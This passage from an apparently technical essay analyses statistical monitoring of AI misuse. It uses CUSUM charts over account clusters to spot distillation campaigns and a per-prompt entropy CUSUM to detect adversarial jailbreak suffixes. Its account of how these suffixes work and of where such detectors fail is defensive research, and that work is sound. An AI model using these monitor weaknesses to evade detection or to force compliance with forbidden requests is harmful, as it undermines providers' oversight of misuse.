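| The cluster with the campaign | Number of clusters | D | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
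| The 200 campaign accounts | 500 | 1.41 | 14 days |
| 100 campaign accounts and 100 others | 500 | 0.71 | 52 days |
| The 200 campaign accounts and 1,800 others | 50 | 0.45 | 98 days |
| All 100,000 accounts | 1 | 0.063 | 1,100 days |

If the team had known the right 200 accounts from the start, detection would have taken about eight days. Searching through 500 perfect clusters adds only six days. Poor clusters add much more delay, but even when nine tenths of the accounts in a cluster are innocent, the delay falls from three years to about three months.

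The scores in a cluster are unlikely to be independent, because the system groups similar requests together. A classifier that overrates a certain phrase will overrate every request that contains it. With a correlation of 0.01 between accounts on the same day, the 14 days in the first row become 40, and with a correlation of 0.1 they become about 240. Removing exact duplicates helps only partly, because near-copies also have nearly identical scores. Subtracting the average of all other accounts doesn't help if the disturbance affects only the cluster's subject.

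Clusters also differ permanently, because some subjects sound more suspicious than others. Suppose the true averages of innocent clusters have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the team uses one baseline for all 500, about 80 innocent clusters lie above the midpoint of 0.05, so their CUSUMs drift upwards and eventually raise an alarm. About 11 lie at least 0.1 above the baseline, as high as the campaign. The team can use an established cluster's own past as its baseline. A new cluster has no past, so a person or a language model must read its requests to tell a campaign from a university course on computer security.

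After the team bans a group of accounts, the cluster's chart should keep running. It will show if the same pattern returns through new accounts a week later, whereas charts on the banned accounts end with the ban. According to 新智元, OpenAI aims to make distillation slower and more expensive, and to reduce how much the operators obtain.

Other responses to suspected misuse can interfere with monitoring of the model. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. An auditor who sends the same probe prompts every day also produces repetitive, automated traffic, so the provider could mistake the auditor for a distiller and send altered answers. The auditor would then report an unannounced change in behaviour that ordinary customers never experienced.

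### Choosing clusters and testing them on the same data

The calculations above assume that the clusters are defined before the scores arrive. If the team uses the same scores to choose a group and to test it, chance alone will produce what looks like strong evidence. In an extreme case, an analyst selects the 200 accounts with the highest scores that day from 100,000 innocent ones. Their average is about 3.2 standard deviations above the baseline, or 45 standard errors. The next day, the same accounts would average about the baseline.

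Clustering by meaning is much less biased than this, but it still gives the team many groups to choose from. If an analyst tries 1,000 unrelated groupings and reports the most suspicious one, that grouping's average will typically be 3.2 standard errors above the baseline even if every account is innocent. Splitting and merging clusters until one stands out has the same effect.

One remedy is for the team to form clusters from data up to yesterday, test them only on today's requests, and start the CUSUM for each new or merged cluster at zero. This discards the evidence that led to the cluster, but if a campaign keeps opening accounts, the later accounts soon provide more. In the OpenAI case, where users averaged four prompts each over two days, the team would have had to learn the pattern from the first users and test it on later ones.

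Fixing the clusters in advance doesn't remove all the bias, because the text of a request determines both its cluster and its score. Requests in a cluster about computer security will tend to score high even if the team drew the cluster's boundaries last month, so the baseline must be the normal score for that kind of request. Alternatively, the team can form groups from information that doesn't come from the text, such as payment methods, timing and internet addresses, which leaves the suspicion scores available for an independent test. Anthropic reports using such links.

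With clusters fixed in advance, a team can also get a guarantee that allows for clusters that come and go. It runs an e-detector on each cluster, such as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic with a daily factor that averages at most 1 given the past. The expected value of this statistic when the cluster closes or raises an alarm is at most the cluster's expected lifetime. By Markov's inequality, the chance of a false alarm at threshold A is at most that lifetime divided by A. Adding this up over all clusters gives

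expected number of false alarms ≤ (expected total of days over all clusters) / A.

With 500 clusters open at any time, 10,000 days contain 5 million cluster-days, so a threshold of 5 million allows at most one false alarm on average. This bound is the same for a few long-lived clusters as for many short-lived ones.

The condition on the daily factor is easy to violate. If the team multiplies the likelihood ratios of 200 accounts as though they were independent, but different accounts' scores on the same day have a correlation of 0.01, the factor for a shift of 0.1 averages 7.3 instead of 1, and the guarantee fails. To avoid this, the team has to calculate the factor from the cluster's average and the measured standard deviation of that average.

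A more practical check is to run the entire system, including the step that forms the clusters, on past traffic that the team believes is innocent. The number of alarms then reflects any bias from choosing clusters. Brown and colleagues do a version of this with held-out data. This check can show whether a system gives a false alarm every week, but a year of traffic can't confirm an ARL of 10,000 days, and undiscovered campaigns in the past data would lead the team to set the threshold too high.

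### A CUSUM within one prompt

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) have already used CUSUM to detect misuse on a much smaller scale, within a single prompt. They treat the prompt as a stream with one score per token and look for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that a program appends to a forbidden request to make the model comply.

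The score is the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by the entropy

H = −Σ p·ln p,

where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that these suffixes often raise it for as long as they last, even when the text reads fluently.

A single prompt has no history to serve as a baseline, so they take the baseline from the system prompt, the provider's fixed instructions that precede every user's message. They subtract the median entropy of the system prompt and divide by a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect. An ordinary CUSUM then adds up these standardised scores Z:

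W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + Z(t) − k), with k = 0 in the main experiments.

The last zero before the alarm estimates where the suffix begins.

The test set had 1,012 prompts with suffixes and 1,012 benign ones, chosen so that both groups were about equally predictable to the model overall. On the open model LLaMA-2-7B, a prompt with a suffix had a higher CUSUM than a benign one 88% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.82. The best of the older methods, which average predictability over short windows, reached 0.74. Nearly 80% of the CUSUM's alarms came inside the suffix, compared with 17–46% for the older methods.

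Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold to maximise F1 on a set in which half the prompts were attacks. If precision and recall were both 0.82, the method would flag 18% of benign prompts. In traffic with one attack per 1,000 prompts, that would be about 220 false alarms for every attack caught. They therefore also tested the CUSUM as a low-compute first stage that selects which prompts to send to a larger safety model. On mostly benign traffic, this avoided 17–22% of the calls to the larger model without reducing the quality of detection.

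Setting k to zero makes the false-alarm rate depend on the length of the prompt. With nothing subtracted, the sum does not tend to fall, and the ARL for independent scores is only about the square of the threshold. A threshold of 20 would give a false alarm about every 400 tokens. Errors in the baseline also build up. The median of a 150-token system prompt has a standard error of roughly 0.1 standard deviations. A median that is 0.1 too low would add 50 to the total over 500 tokens, more than twice the movement expected from chance, so a long benign document could easily set off the chart.

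Using k = −0.5, which adds to the sum at every token, improved F1 on all six models in the study, possibly because longer prompts gain more from this addition and a suffix makes a prompt longer.

A team that monitors accounts could score each prompt by its highest CUSUM value. A chart on a cluster could then accumulate scores too low to trigger an alarm on any one prompt.

### The cost in privacy

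To compare accounts, a provider must process many innocent users' data together. Brown and colleagues' monitor stores text from suspicious conversations and may show it to a language model judging a different user's request. SUM-CUSUM needs much less data, because the central system receives only one number per account. But even an alarm based on totals reveals a little about the underlying data.

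*Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* limits this with a private version of SUM-CUSUM, which adds fresh random noise to the total every day and shifts the threshold once, at the start, by a random amount. Both the noise and the shift follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the bell curve. Its scale is 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one observation can change a stream's daily evidence and ε sets the strength of the protection. Changing one observation then changes the probability of an alarm on any particular day by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.22 when ε = 0.2.

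Normal scores have no upper limit, so the analyst must cap the evidence. In the running example, a daily cap of ±0.3, which corresponds to scores about three standard deviations from the baseline, gives Δ = 0.6. For ε = 0.2, the added noise has a standard deviation of 8.5, while the total over 1,000 streams already varies by about 32, so the noise should slow detection only moderately.

The theory gives a more pessimistic picture. As the ARL γ grows, the paper's upper bound on the delay approaches

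ln γ / (min(ε/(2Δ), 1) × I),

where I is the total evidence per day from the changed streams. With ε = 0.2 and Δ = 0.6, the bound is six times as long as without privacy. The guarantee for the ARL is also very loose when there are many streams. Even at a privacy setting weak enough to have no cost in this formula, guaranteeing an ARL of 10,000 days with 1,000 streams requires a threshold of about 2,170. By the earlier rough calculation, ordinary SUM-CUSUM needs about 1,090. With the higher threshold, a shift of 0.1 in every stream would take about five months to detect instead of 11 days. A team would do better to set the threshold by simulation.

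The tests were much smaller than this. In simulations with five streams, the private version was slightly slower than the ordinary one. In an example with data from nine household devices, such as doorbells and security cameras, the private version raised an alarm soon after malicious traffic began. All the theory assumes that the streams are independent and change at the same time.

The protection also covers only a single observation, not all of a person's data. If an account contributes 30 daily scores and ε is 1 for each, the limit for the whole account is a factor of e^30, which provides no protection. Any later step that identifies which streams changed must reveal something about particular accounts.

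Private totals might still be useful between companies. The NSA, CISA and the FBI want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, since a campaign may use several of them. Each company could share a noisy daily total for a particular pattern of requests without handing over any conversations. The companies would first have to agree on the pattern, because a total over all their accounts would hide a small campaign, as an average does within one company.
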